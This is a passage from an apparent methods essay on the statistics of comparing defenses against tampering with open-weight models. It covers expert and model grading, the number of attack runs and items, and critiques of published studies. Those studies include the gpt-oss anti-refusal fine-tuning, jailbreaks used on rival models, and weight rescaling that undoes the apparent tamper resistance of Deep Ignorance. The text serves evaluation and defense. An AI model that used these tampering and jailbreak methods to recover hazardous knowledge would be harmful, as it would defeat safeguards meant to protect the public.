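$$\frac{1}{1-r^2\left(1-\dfrac{\text{labeled}}{\text{total}}\right)}.$$

With 50 labeled answers out of 200 and an $r^2$ of 0.4, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.4 × 0.75), or about 1.43, so the 50 expert labels are as informative as about 71 would be without the grader. Even a perfect grader could raise that only to 200, the size of the set. On a 70-item set with 35 labels, the same grader would make the labels as informative as only about 44.

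Arawjo considers a judge worth using when $r^2$ is at least about 0.4 (a kappa of about 0.6). In his simulations with 1,000 items, adding such a judge made the expert labels as informative, on average, as about 1.6 times as many labels without it. Below an $r^2$ of about 0.2, he advises using only the expert grades. His evalstats software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 expert labels, and he recommends at least 30 for each model, because the method can do worse than the expert grades alone when there are very few labels.

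A grader that passes this test on an undefended model may fail it on a well-defended one. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, $r^2$ is 0.70 at a true score of 25%, 0.41 at 5% and 0.23 at 2%. At 2%, most of the grader's passes are false, so they are weak evidence of which answers the experts would pass. At that score, combining the grader's labels with expert labels on 50 of the 200 answers gives only about as much precision as 60 expert labels alone.

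#### Correcting a comparison

To compare two defenses, experts should grade both models' answers to the same randomly chosen items. In the earlier example of two equal defenses, the model grader's scores would be higher than the experts' by an average of 2 points for defense A and 10 points for defense B. Subtracting these errors removes the false 8-point difference.

The correction is itself uncertain, though. With 30 labels per model and errors independent between the two models, its standard error in this example is about 8 points, as large as the bias it removes. The corrected interval accounts for this uncertainty, so it is too wide to separate two defenses that differ by a few points. The correction worked well in Arawjo's simulation of the judge that rewarded length. With 15 labeled items per prompt, it estimated the new prompt's gain at 1.43 points out of 25 (95% interval 0.53 to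 2.32), close to the true gain of 1.5.

### Which correction survives tampering

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples whenever the grader is imperfect. They also compared the methods on real chatbot preferences, using 10% of the data as labels. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. An interval 76 points wide is nearly useless, even though it almost always contains the true value.

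The proof assumes that the labels are a random sample of the answers the tester wants to score. When studying tampering, a tester may be tempted to label one model's answers and reuse the correction for another model, which breaks this assumption. Suppose experts label answers from an undefended model with a true score of 60%, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The grader reports 58%, so prediction-powered inference adds 2 points. A defended model has a true score of 10%, but the grader reports 18%. Adding the same 2 points gives 20%, twice the true score. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the true score, (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 10%.

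Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They kept the true score of the test answers at 50% and varied the share of correct answers among the labeled ones from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference became biased as soon as that share differed from 50%, but the Rogan-Gladen correction did not. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work, so the two groups' results don't conflict.

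But the Rogan-Gladen correction allows only the share of correct answers to differ between models. The grader must have the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' answers, and a defense that changes how a model writes could change those too. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, test for this kind of problem separately for each model. They estimated how a judge's scores relate to more reliable ones on one model's answers, then checked the relationship on a small labeled sample from each of four others. It held for three ordinary variants but failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful, overstating its quality by 0.31 on average. The more reliable scores came from a stronger language model, not from people. When a model fails the check, they advise collecting new labels for it or declining to report its score.

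Auditing a few dozen answers this way catches only large failures. If the grader is wrong on about 10% of answers, 30 expert labels give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 16 points, which is larger than the difference between the defenses in the running example. For a close comparison, it is safer to label a random sample of every tampered model's answers and use the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. If the set is small or the scores are near zero, it is better for experts to grade every answer.

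## How to divide a fixed amount of expert time

An expert can spend an hour writing part of a new item, grading answers from another attack run, grading more answers from an existing run, or grading some answers a second time. Each option reduces a different part of the uncertainty in a comparison of two defenses. To choose among them, a tester needs a formula that combines all these parts.

### One formula for a paired comparison

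Suppose two defenses face the same $n$ items. Each defense has $S$ attack runs, each tampered model answers every item $K$ times, and experts grade each answer $R$ times. (An earlier formula used $R$ for attack runs; here it counts gradings.) The variance of the difference between the two average scores is

$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{n}+\frac{2V_{\text{attack}}}{S}+\frac{2V_{\text{answer}}}{nSK}+\frac{2V_{\text{grade}}}{nSKR}.$$

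The item and answer terms extend Miller's formula for paired comparisons, which does not account for attack runs or graders. The grading term has the same form as the one in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks that language models grade.

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance, from item to item, of the gap between the two defenses' chances of a correct answer. The other three components belong to each defense separately, so they count twice. The worked example uses these invented values:

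| Component | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $V_{\text{item}}$ | 0.06 | The gap between the defenses has a standard deviation of 24 points across items |
| $V_{\text{attack}}$ | 0.0016 | Scores of tampered models from the same attack have a standard deviation of 4 points |
| $V_{\text{answer}}$ | 0.12 | With the grading noise, two answers to one item get different grades 34% of the time |
| $V_{\text{grade}}$ | 0.05 | Two gradings of one answer disagree 10% of the time |

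These values are somewhat pessimistic because they imply that, with one answer per item and a true difference of 15 points, the two models' grades would differ on about 42% of the items. The running example assumes 30%.

The formula holds only under three conditions. The items must be independent, or $n$ must be the effective number of questions. An attack run must raise or lower a model's chances by the same amount on every item. Each grader must grade the same share of both defenses' answers and be equally strict with both, so that differences in strictness between graders cancel. The last two conditions are doubtful, and a later part of this section relaxes them.

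### What 100 hours of grading can buy

The minimum detectable difference is 2.8 times the square root of the variance. With 60 items, one attack run per defense, one answer per item and one grading per answer, the four variance terms are 0.0010, 0.0032, 0.0040 and 0.0017. They add up to 0.0099, so the minimum detectable difference is about 28 points.

A grading takes ten minutes in this example, twice the time assumed earlier. The five hours per new item, including review, are a guess.

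| Items | Runs per defense | Answers per item and run | Gradings per defense | Minimum detectable difference | Grading hours, both defenses | Writing hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 28 points | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 300 | 20 points | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 300 | 15 points | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 600 | 12 points | 200 | 0 |
| 120 | 5 | 1 | 600 | 12 points | 200 | 300 |

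Grading five answers from one run takes the same 100 hours as grading one answer from each of five runs, but the second design can detect a difference of 15 points, while the first can detect only differences of at least 20. This advantage doesn't depend on the invented values, because the number of runs, $S$, divides every term that the number of answers per run, $K$, divides, and the attack term as well. Repeated answers make sense only when runs are scarce. Ten runs like those in *Deep Ignorance*, at about 17 hours each, would take 170 hours on one machine but no extra expert time.

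With a single run per defense, the minimum detectable difference can't fall below about 16 points, even with unlimited items and answers. Miller calculates that using ten answers per item instead of one on a 198-item set lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. If the two models were single tampered versions of two defenses, it would fall only from about 21 points to 18, given the attack variance assumed here.

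Using a single run per defense also causes false alarms, because the data contain no information about variation between runs. If two defenses are equally good on average, an ordinary paired test at the 5% level, which ignores that variation, will find a significant difference with 60 items about 11% of the time with one answer per item and about 22% with five. The extra answers measure the two particular tampered models more precisely, but those models may differ only by luck. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern for variation between graders and prompts, with the coverage of ordinary confidence intervals falling as the number of items grew.

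Grading every answer twice would be a poor use of time. In the design with five runs, it would double the grading hours and lower the minimum detectable difference only from 14.7 points to 14.3.

### When to write new items

Doubling the set to 120 items takes 500 expert hours and gives a minimum detectable difference of 11.6 points. Ten attack runs on the original 60 items take 200 hours and give 12.2 points. If the tester spent all 500 hours grading answers to the original items, 25 runs per defense would lower the figure to 10.3 points. Grading more runs is therefore a better use of expert time here than writing new items if each item takes five hours to write, but the two would be about equally effective if each took one hour.

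For a given number of gradings per defense, $G$, with one answer per item and run, the number of items that minimizes the variance is

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{G\,V_{\text{item}}}{2V_{\text{attack}}}}.$$

With 300 gradings, this gives 75 items and four runs. That design can detect a difference of 14.6 points, practically the same as with 60 items and five runs. A set of 60 is therefore close to the best size for this budget, even if new items took no expert time to write.

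When the difference to detect is small, writing more items becomes a better use of expert time than grading more runs. With 60 items, the item term alone keeps the minimum detectable difference above about 9 points, however many runs the tester makes. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 33 runs per defense and 660 hours of grading. With 120 items, it would take eight runs per defense, with 320 hours of grading and 300 hours of writing.

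New items are also more valuable when the defenses affect different subjects, because $V_{\text{item}}$ is then larger. If $V_{\text{item}}$ were 0.10, the smallest detectable difference would be about 14 points with ten runs on 60 items and just under 13 points with five runs on 120 items. A new item can also be reused in later comparisons if it stays private, whereas a grading is useful in only one study.

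### Two terms the formula leaves out

An attack run might recover some subjects better than others, and the items affected could change with the seed. This adds a term $2V_{\text{attack×item}}/(nS)$, which shrinks with more items or more runs but not with more answers, so it strengthens the case for more runs. If $V_{\text{attack×item}}$ is 0.03, an invented value, the minimum detectable difference rises from 20 points to 22 with one run and five answers, but by less than a point with five runs.

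A grader who is stricter with one defense than with the other is a bigger problem. With $J$ graders, the extra term is $2V_{\text{grader×defense}}/J$, which does not depend on $n$ or $S$. Suppose a grader's leniency toward a given defense varies around that grader's usual level with a standard deviation of 3 points. The smallest difference the five-run design can detect then rises from 15 points to about 19 with one grader, or to 16 with three.

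Anand measured terms of this kind with about 350,000 grades from nine language models. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, a single grader drawn from six current models could not reach the usual standard of reliability, however many items it graded. Five graders reached it with 30 items. Part of the problem was a generic rubric that asked for a score from 0 to 5. In a matched comparison, switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, wider scale and reference answers cut the number of graders needed from 18 to 3. Hazard items usually come with a reference answer or a detailed rubric, so their graders may disagree less about which defense is better, but that needs measuring.

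Asking graders which of two answers is better nearly eliminated the disagreement in the same study. But it also created a bias toward the answer shown first, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A tester could show each pair in both orders and use the preferences to rank two defenses. The preferences wouldn't give a recovered score, though, and a choice between two wrong answers is weak evidence about hazard.

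The tester can use more graders without increasing the number of gradings. *CyclicJudge* (2026) describes a rotation in which graders take turns across the set and each answer is graded once. Their biases cancel when averaged over the panel, and each grader can still grade both models' answers to an item.

If some expert time remains for second gradings, spreading it evenly across items is wasteful. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes giving more gradings to the items whose grades vary most. In a small hazard set, two matching grades are weak evidence that an item is easy to grade, so an expert's note that an answer is borderline may be a better guide to which items need a second grading. The same rule has to apply to both defenses.

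### From a pilot to a design

Planning starts with the smallest difference in score that would change a decision. Suppose a developer would adopt the more expensive defense A only if it lowered the recovered score by at least 15 points. A study that can detect a 5-point difference would then waste expert time, and one that can detect only differences of 28 points or more would rarely help.

The next step is a small crossed pilot, in which every tampered model answers the same items and the same experts grade all the models. For example, two defenses with three attack runs each could answer 20 items twice, which produces 240 answers. If a second expert grades 40 of them again, the pilot takes 280 gradings, or about 47 hours. The variance components then come from different kinds of disagreement:

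| Component | Estimate from the pilot |
|---|---|
| $V_{\text{grade}}$ | Half the share of answers on which two gradings disagree |
| $V_{\text{answer}}$ | Half the share of repeated answers with different grades, minus $V_{\text{grade}}$ |
| $V_{\text{attack}}$ | Variance of the run scores within each defense, minus the part that answers and gradings explain |
| $V_{\text{item}}$ | Variance across items of the difference between the defenses, minus the part that runs, answers and gradings explain |

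A mixed model, a regression that treats items and runs as random draws, can estimate all four together. In its report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST recommends considering such models. Using real and simulated data, NIST found that a well-specified model quantifies uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages and shows how difficult each item is.

The tester then simulates candidate designs. Each simulated study draws a chance of success for every item, shifts it for each attack run, generates answers and grades, and applies the planned test. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the power of the design, and setting the true difference to zero gives the false alarm rate. The formula is enough for a first selection, but a simulation can include things the formula omits, such as related questions, scores near zero and the small number of runs. In the design with five runs,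 for example, estimating the spread between runs from the data adds nearly a point to the 15.

Comparing designs by projected error and cost can save a lot of work. Messing did this for 360 possible designs of a safety benchmark with 141 items. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading prompt cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the original design. The largest design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, cut it by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much as the original. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, a pilot of 30 questions indicated that it was best to add questions first and vary the prompt wording second. Asking every question three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error for the same number of model calls.

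#### How far to trust the pilot

A pilot of this size gives a very imprecise estimate of the attack variance. Even with no answer noise, if three runs on each of two defenses gave a standard deviation of 4 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 11.5. The minimum detectable difference of the five-run design could then be anywhere from 14 to 24 points.

Answer noise makes this worse. With 20 items answered twice, answers and gradings contribute a variance of 0.0043 to each run's score, more than twice the attack variance of 0.0016. After this noise is subtracted, the estimated attack variance would be negative in about 43% of such pilots. A tester who rounds a negative estimate to zero would conclude that one run is enough.

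Public multiple-choice questions can help because they need no expert grading. Ten runs per defense on several hundred WMDP questions would shrink the uncertainty to between 3 and 6 points. This assumes that runs differ as much in producing answers as in recognizing them, so it is prudent to repeat the simulation with the attack variance doubled and quadrupled, and to pick a design that still works.

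The problem isn't specific to attacks. Anand's estimate of the variance between systems rested on a few dozen systems, and its uncertainty exceeded 100% of the estimate. The uncertainty in the detectable difference was only about 7%, because that difference depended on components with far more data behind them. In a hazard study, the detectable difference depends directly on the attack variance, so uncertainty about that variance carries over to it.

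The projection's ranking of designs is more robust than its predicted precision. In Messing's simulations with the default settings, the projection identified the most useful single change every time.

A pilot calculation can also mislead if it counts repeated answers as separate items. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, Lamberti (2026) compared two ways of giving a model feedback on code, using 36 tasks, each repeated 13 times. The pilot calculation treated the resulting 468 pairs as independent. For one outcome, they carried about as much information as 45 independent pairs, so the calculation didn't apply to the final analysis.

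#### The analysis plan

Before the main study begins, the tester should record the chosen design and the analysis. This plan should include the main comparison, the test, the number of items, runs and answers, and the rules for handling refusals, unreadable answers, and attack runs that crash or ruin the model. Without a rule for failed runs, a tester could change the result by dropping runs after seeing their scores. Before running a later round of experiments, Lamberti committed the plans to a public repository. An institution with a private question set can do the same, since the plan doesn't have to reveal any questions.

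### Looking at the results early

Grading half the answers might be enough to show a large difference. But a tester who checks five times at even intervals, and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, has a false alarm rate of about 14%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the same problem for confidence intervals, whose coverage is guaranteed only if the number of questions is fixed in advance.

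Planned interim looks avoid this by using stricter thresholds. One common rule from clinical trials stops the study halfway if $z$ is beyond 2.80 in either direction, and otherwise requires 1.98 at the end instead of 1.96. The final threshold is almost unchanged, so the study loses hardly any power. If the true difference equals the minimum detectable difference, the chance of stopping halfway is about 21%. If the true difference is 1.5 times that size, the chance is about 57%. Stopping halfway would save 50 of the 100 hours in the five-run design.

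The first half should be a random half of the items, with answers from every run of both defenses. Because it already includes all the runs, it can provide more than half of the final information. In the five-run example, it provides about 57%, so the tester should calculate the threshold for 57%.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that stays valid however often the tester looks at the results. *CELEUS* (2026) builds such intervals for benchmarks in which a cheaper model's predictions stand in for some of the answers. This flexibility makes the intervals wider. A standard version for normally distributed data is at best about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, so planned looks are the better choice for a small set with one or two natural stopping points. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that some sequential tests require independent samples,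 and that the stopping point of a sequential test can differ when someone repeats the study.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian tool for early stopping on about 200 items with ten answers each. The tool stopped when the interval around the score was narrow enough or had nearly stopped shrinking. It cut 57% to 97% of the planned answers while barely changing the scores. The savings were this large because the tests planned so many answers, and there would be little to cut from 60 items with one answer from each run. The tool's target in these tests was a 97% interval 5 points wide, which would take about 1,600 independent items at a score of 30%.

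Pilditch recognizes that stopping early is risky when successes are rare. When the estimated score is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop. A strong defense with a recovered score of 3% would not trigger this protection.

Any of these methods can fail if the tester improves the tampering attack between looks, because the early and late answers then come from different kinds of tampered model and the thresholds no longer apply. A look after only one or two runs is also risky, since an attack that works with one seed in five will usually not have succeeded yet.

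### Pooling private sets

Two institutions with 60 items each could test the same defenses and combine their results. If both tested the same five tampered models per defense, the minimum detectable difference would fall from 15 points to 12, as with a single set of 120, without anyone having to write new items. If each institution made its own five runs per defense with the same attack settings, the minimum would fall to about 10 points, because the pooled study would contain ten runs per defense.

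Two institutions can combine their results without exchanging questions. Each can grade the answers to its own questions and share the item-by-item score differences under anonymous labels, or just the average difference and its variance components. If both use the same tampered models, their results share the random variation from those attack runs, so the combined analysis must not treat the results as independent.

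Pooling assumes that the two sets measure much the same thing. One set might consist of failed laboratory protocols and the other of questions about rare facts, and a defense could help by 20 points on one and 2 on the other. The pooled average would be 11 points with equal numbers of items from each set, but a different mix would change it. Two sets are too few to estimate how much the effect varies between sets, so the institutions should always report the separate results too. They also need a shared grading standard, which they can check by having both groups of experts grade the same answers to some harmless questions.

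A successful tampering attack produces a model with recovered hazardous knowledge, so sending its weights to a partner carries a risk. The institutions could instead share the attack's settings and each run it themselves, provided they can reproduce each other's results on a public question set.

Owners who don't want to exchange their private question sets could instead use a neutral host. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), NIST has opened a testbed where developers can have models tested on data they never see, although its first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, not hazard questions. A host for hazard questions would need permission to hold both the questions and the tampered models, and holding both would make it an attractive target for theft.

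### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model estimates all the items, runs and defenses together. For example, it treats the attack runs on one defense as draws from a common distribution and pulls each run's estimate toward their average, most strongly when a run has few answers or the runs seem similar. A prior on the variances keeps the estimated variation between runs from falling to zero just because three runs happened to score alike.

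Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, developed HiBayES, a framework for evaluations with nested data, including some with fewer than 20 observations. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, added a step that groups prompts by similarity of meaning and allows for dependence within each group. This step reduced the average error by 4% to 73% on tests of robustness to hostile prompts. It could be useful for a private question set that doesn't label which questions are related.

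Arawjo, whose software uses non-Bayesian methods, concedes that Bayesian inference has advantages in small studies and that its probability statements are closer to how people already read intervals. But a Bayesian interval from a small set can still be too narrow. In a simulation by Pilditch with moderate variation between items, 94% intervals from the hierarchical model for right-or-wrong answers contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The tester should therefore check the hierarchical model with the same simulation as any other analysis.

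The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the scores, the tester has no reason to expect one run to score higher than another. Runs that differ only in their seed satisfy this. If the runs come from nine different attacks, or from a mild attack and one ten times as long, the model must include those differences for the assumption to hold.

Even when runs are exchangeable, pulling their scores toward the average can hide the most important result. Suppose five runs on a defense score 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 25%, and answer and grading noise has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. A simple version of the model would pull the 25% down to about 17%, because much of the gap could be luck. If the fifth run really did recover more knowledge, the lower figure understates what an attacker could keep. Asking that tampered model the items again would test this better than relying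 on the distribution of the other four scores. The adjustment does little harm to comparisons of the defenses' average scores.

### Borrowing from a larger public set

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, EMNLP 2024) addresses the related problem of estimating a model's accuracy on one topic when a data set has only a few questions about it. Its empirical Bayes estimate combines the model's average on those questions with a prediction from its accuracy on other topics. This estimate was consistently more precise than either the average or the prediction alone. Its intervals were narrower than those from the direct average, and their coverage was close to the intended level.

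A tester could adapt the idea by treating the private set as the small topic and a public set such as WMDP as the source of the prediction. The weight on the private score is

$$w=\frac{A}{A+D},$$

where $D$ is the variance of the private score due to chance and $A$ is the variance of the true private scores around their predictions.

In an invented example, a tampered model scores 30% on 60 private items, with a standard error of 5.9 points. Its public score predicts a private score of 40%, and such predictions are typically off by 6 points. The two estimates get almost equal weight, so the combined estimate is about 35%. Its standard error is 4.2 points, about the same as a private set of nearly 120 items would give.

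The benefit depends on knowing the typical prediction error. Fogliato and colleagues worked with many topics within one data set, whereas a tester has one private set and perhaps ten tampered models. The tester could derive the prediction rule from ordinary models' scores, but tampering can make that rule inaccurate. For example, fine-tuning might teach a model to recognize correct options without enabling it to explain a failed experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that some attacks on their filtered models had a similar effect.

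Suppose such a model's true private score is 15%, but its public score still predicts 40%. The combined estimate will average about 24%, and its interval will be narrower than the one from the private items alone. The combined estimate can also be too low. If a developer removed the documents that answer the public questions but left related material in the training data, a low public score would make the defense look better than it is on the private set.

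Landesberg and Narayan's check for model graders suits this problem. Evaluators would compare the prediction with the direct private score for each tampered model, and stop borrowing when the two clearly disagree. The check is weak with 60 items. In the example, the gap between prediction and private score would have a standard deviation of about 8 points even if the rule worked perfectly, so a 10-point gap would pass the check.

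Borrowing is most useful for planning, such as choosing which attacks to carry forward or guessing the variances before a pilot. For the main comparison, the tester should report the difference on the private items first, with the combined estimate beside it, because a narrower interval may come entirely from assuming that tampering didn't change the relation between the two sets.

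## What published comparisons of tampered models can support

Published studies of tampered models rarely report everything needed for the calculations above. Most give the number of questions, fewer give the number of answers per question, and hardly any publish item-by-item results. This section therefore gives detectable differences as ranges, assuming that two models get different grades on 20% to 30% of right-or-wrong items and that item-by-item differences between their rubric scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. The ranges also assume one answer per item and ignore variation between attack runs.

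### The claim that gpt-oss adds little risk

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning and a web browser to train gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. They compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They describe one training run and report bootstrapped 95% intervals, but don't state how many answers the model gave to each biology question. For the four outside tests run with SecureBio, the only result they give in the text is the average lead over DeepSeek R1.

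| Question set | Items | Result for tampered gpt-oss | Detectable difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Not published | Comparable to Kimi K2 | 9 to 21, if 50 to 200 items |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | 12 to 15 |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Not published | Within noise of all three rivals | 6 to 12, if 50 to 200 items |
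| TroubleshootingBench | 52 | Significantly better than the rivals | 17 to 21 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Not published | In the average below | 9 to 21, if 50 to 200 items |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | In the average below | 9 to 11 |
| Virology troubleshooting, text only | 101 | In the average below | 12 to 15 |
| World-class Biology | 70 | In the average below | 10 to 18 |
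| Average of the four outside tests | 371 plus the pathogen test | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing | 5 to 9 |

If the model answered each question many times, the detectable differences could be up to about 40% smaller, assuming two thirds of the noise came from variation between answers to the same question. A lower share would make the reduction smaller.

#### The lead on TroubleshootingBench

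On 52 questions with one answer each, a lead must be at least 10 points to be significant by the mid-p version of McNemar's test, and about 12 to 15 points if 20% to 30% of the items are discordant. The gpt-oss model already had a significant lead before the extra training, so the fact that nobody tampered with the rivals doesn't explain its lead.

This reading depends on what the bootstrap redrew. If Wallace and colleagues redrew only the model's answers, as they did for their hacking challenges, a lead of about 7 points would have been significant with four answers per question and an answer variance of 0.12 (both invented), but only for those 52 questions. The caption labels the hacking intervals as 95%, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals. Actual 95% intervals would be about a fifth wider.

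#### The average lead on the outside tests

Suppose gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1 by an average of 4 points. The 95% interval would run from about 0 to 8 points under the most favorable assumptions in the table and from −2 to 10 under the least favorable. The data alone therefore don't clearly show whether gpt-oss was ahead.

These intervals describe one tampered model. If another training run with a different seed could easily have scored 4 points higher or lower on average (also an invented figure), even the narrower interval would grow to about −5 to 13. Repeating the training would have been expensive, because the study simulates an attacker who can spend millions of dollars on computing. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the anti-refusal training, so repeating only that training with new seeds might have roughly shown the variation at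 a much lower cost.

#### Little added risk as an equivalence claim

Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability but doesn't substantially advance what open-weight models can do. This is closer to a claim of equivalence than of difference, but they didn't set the margin that an equivalence test needs.

With an average lead of 4 points, a one-sided 95% bound puts the true lead over DeepSeek R1 below about 7 to 9 points. The outside tests would therefore support the claim with a margin of 10 points but not 5. For the long-form questions, "within noise" is compatible with a wider range of leads. If the observed difference was just short of significant, the true lead could be as large as 17 points with 50 items, or 8 points with 200.

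Those long-form scores also depend on how well the testers got the other models to answer. Some refused, so the testers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling. If any model still withheld information, its score would have been too low, and gpt-oss would have looked more capable by comparison than it was.

Comparing gpt-oss with the best rival on each test creates a bias in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues say that on most of the tests, some other open-weight model already scores at or near the level of gpt-oss without browsing. The best rival can be a different model on each test, and part of its score may be luck. If three rivals each had a true accuracy of 30%, the highest of their scores on 52 questions would be too high by about 5 percentage points on average if their errors were independent, or 4 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. An attacker also has to pick a model,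 and it won't necessarily be the best on every test.

The conclusion has other support. OpenAI had judged its o3 model to be below the "High" capability threshold in its safety framework, and tampered gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of the four internal biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. Wallace and colleagues also expect most differences in setup to favor gpt-oss, since it had extra training and better tools. A rival that matches it is therefore probably at least as capable. That argument is reasonable for the tests where a rival did match it, but it doesn't help with TroubleshootingBench.

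The gpt-oss study cautions that its results are noisy and that it isn't meant to settle the model's risk level by itself. I think the evidence supports the view that gpt-oss was not far ahead of its rivals on most of these tests. It doesn't show that the models were equivalent, and the TroubleshootingBench results suggest that they differed on at least one skill.

Small leads can also add up. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. If each of five releases were 4 points better than the last, the total gain would be 20 points, yet tests like these could find no significant difference at any step. Comparing each release with a fixed reference model, as well as with the latest rivals, would reveal the cumulative gain.

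#### How a null result gets stronger when others cite it

The comparison with o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained on about twice as much biology text as gpt-oss, has the same weakness. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss's biology performance was in line with its general ability and concluded that filtering out biology text hadn't led to "easy wins." A 108-question test would miss a true 10-point loss in roughly 35% to 53% of studies, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

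Casper and colleagues later cite this result as finding one implementation of filtering ineffective, although they add that implementation details may matter. Publishing the smallest detectable difference alongside the original result would have made "no clear effect" harder to read as "no effect."

### What larger question sets gain

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) avoids much of this uncertainty by using 868 multiple-choice questions, and 1,076 questions in the version that scores each answer separately. With sets of this size, the smallest detectable difference between two tampered models is about 4 to 5 points, compared with 15 to 18 on a set of 70. The separate-answer version also has no noise from generating text.

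The extra precision matters because multiple choice narrows the range of possible scores. The undefended model scored about 50% on the full public benchmark, and guessing gets 25%, so even a perfect defense could lower the score by only about 25 points unless it made the model worse than chance. A comparison on 70 questions could reliably detect a defense only if it removed more than half of those 25 points, while one on 868 questions can detect the loss of about a fifth of them.

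With so many questions, the attack runs become the main source of uncertainty. Suppose the scores of tampered models vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each defense has four runs. The detectable difference is then about 9 points, and even unlimited questions would reduce it only to about 8. The four runs in the study used different settings, which helps find a strong attack but makes it hard to tell how much any one attack's result depends on the seed.

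In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as with existing defenses applied to a finished model. This result doesn't depend on a difference of a few points, so sampling error in the questions is unlikely to explain it, though it could still depend on which attacks they tried.

The larger sets test models without reference material and don't test whether they can explain a failed experiment. In separate tests, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, as it might be after a web search. None of the defenses they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with this kind of retrieval. Adding more questions to a closed-book test would not have revealed that weakness.

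### A problem that more questions would not expose

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* depends on how the model's weights are scaled. The same model can be represented with many different weight scalings, and some are easier to fine-tune than others.

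A toy model with two weights shows why. Suppose its output depends only on the product $ab$. The weights $a=2$ and $b=3$ give a product of 6, and so do $a=20$ and $b=0.3$. Both versions give the same output for every input. But a small step of gradient descent, the basic method of training, changes the product by an amount proportional to

$$a^2+b^2,$$

which is 13 for the first version and about 400 for the second. The same training step therefore moves the second version about 31 times as far.

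The attention layers of a language model, which determine how strongly each word influences the others, contain paired groups of weights. Rosati and colleagues multiplied one group by a constant and divided the matching group by the same constant. This leaves the model's answers unchanged, apart from rounding error, but changes how the model responds to an attack.

They applied this rescaling to the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,173 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested the models on the other 100. They ran the attack three times on each version, changing only the order of the training questions. Grading was automatic and based on the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters.

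| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Even the unfiltered model, once slowed, looked more resistant than the filtered model as released.

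To expose this problem, a tester has to try different kinds of attack, including low-compute changes to the model before fine-tuning. More questions would not have exposed it in the original study. Before the attack, the rescaled and original versions give the same answers to every possible question. After an attack on the released versions, a larger set would measure the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models more precisely, but only for that scaling and that attack. Repeating the attack with new seeds wouldn't help either, because every run would start from the same scaling.

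#### How strong the evidence is

Rosati and colleagues make their broadest claim in the introduction, that the filtered models' resistance is an artifact of the scaling. Their held-out results are less conclusive. Speeding up the filtered model reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0. Counting only the variation between runs, the 95% intervals are about −4 to 21 for the 8.7-point improvement and about −5 to 17 for the remaining gap, so both include zero. The effect of slowing down the unfiltered model is clearer, a loss of 17.3 points with an interval of about 6 to 29.

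All these scores also come from the same 100 held-out questions, a set about as small as the private ones. A single comparison on 100 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 12 to 15 points or more. The step counts are coarse too, because accuracy was logged every 25 steps, and the medians of 125 and 150 are just one logging interval apart.

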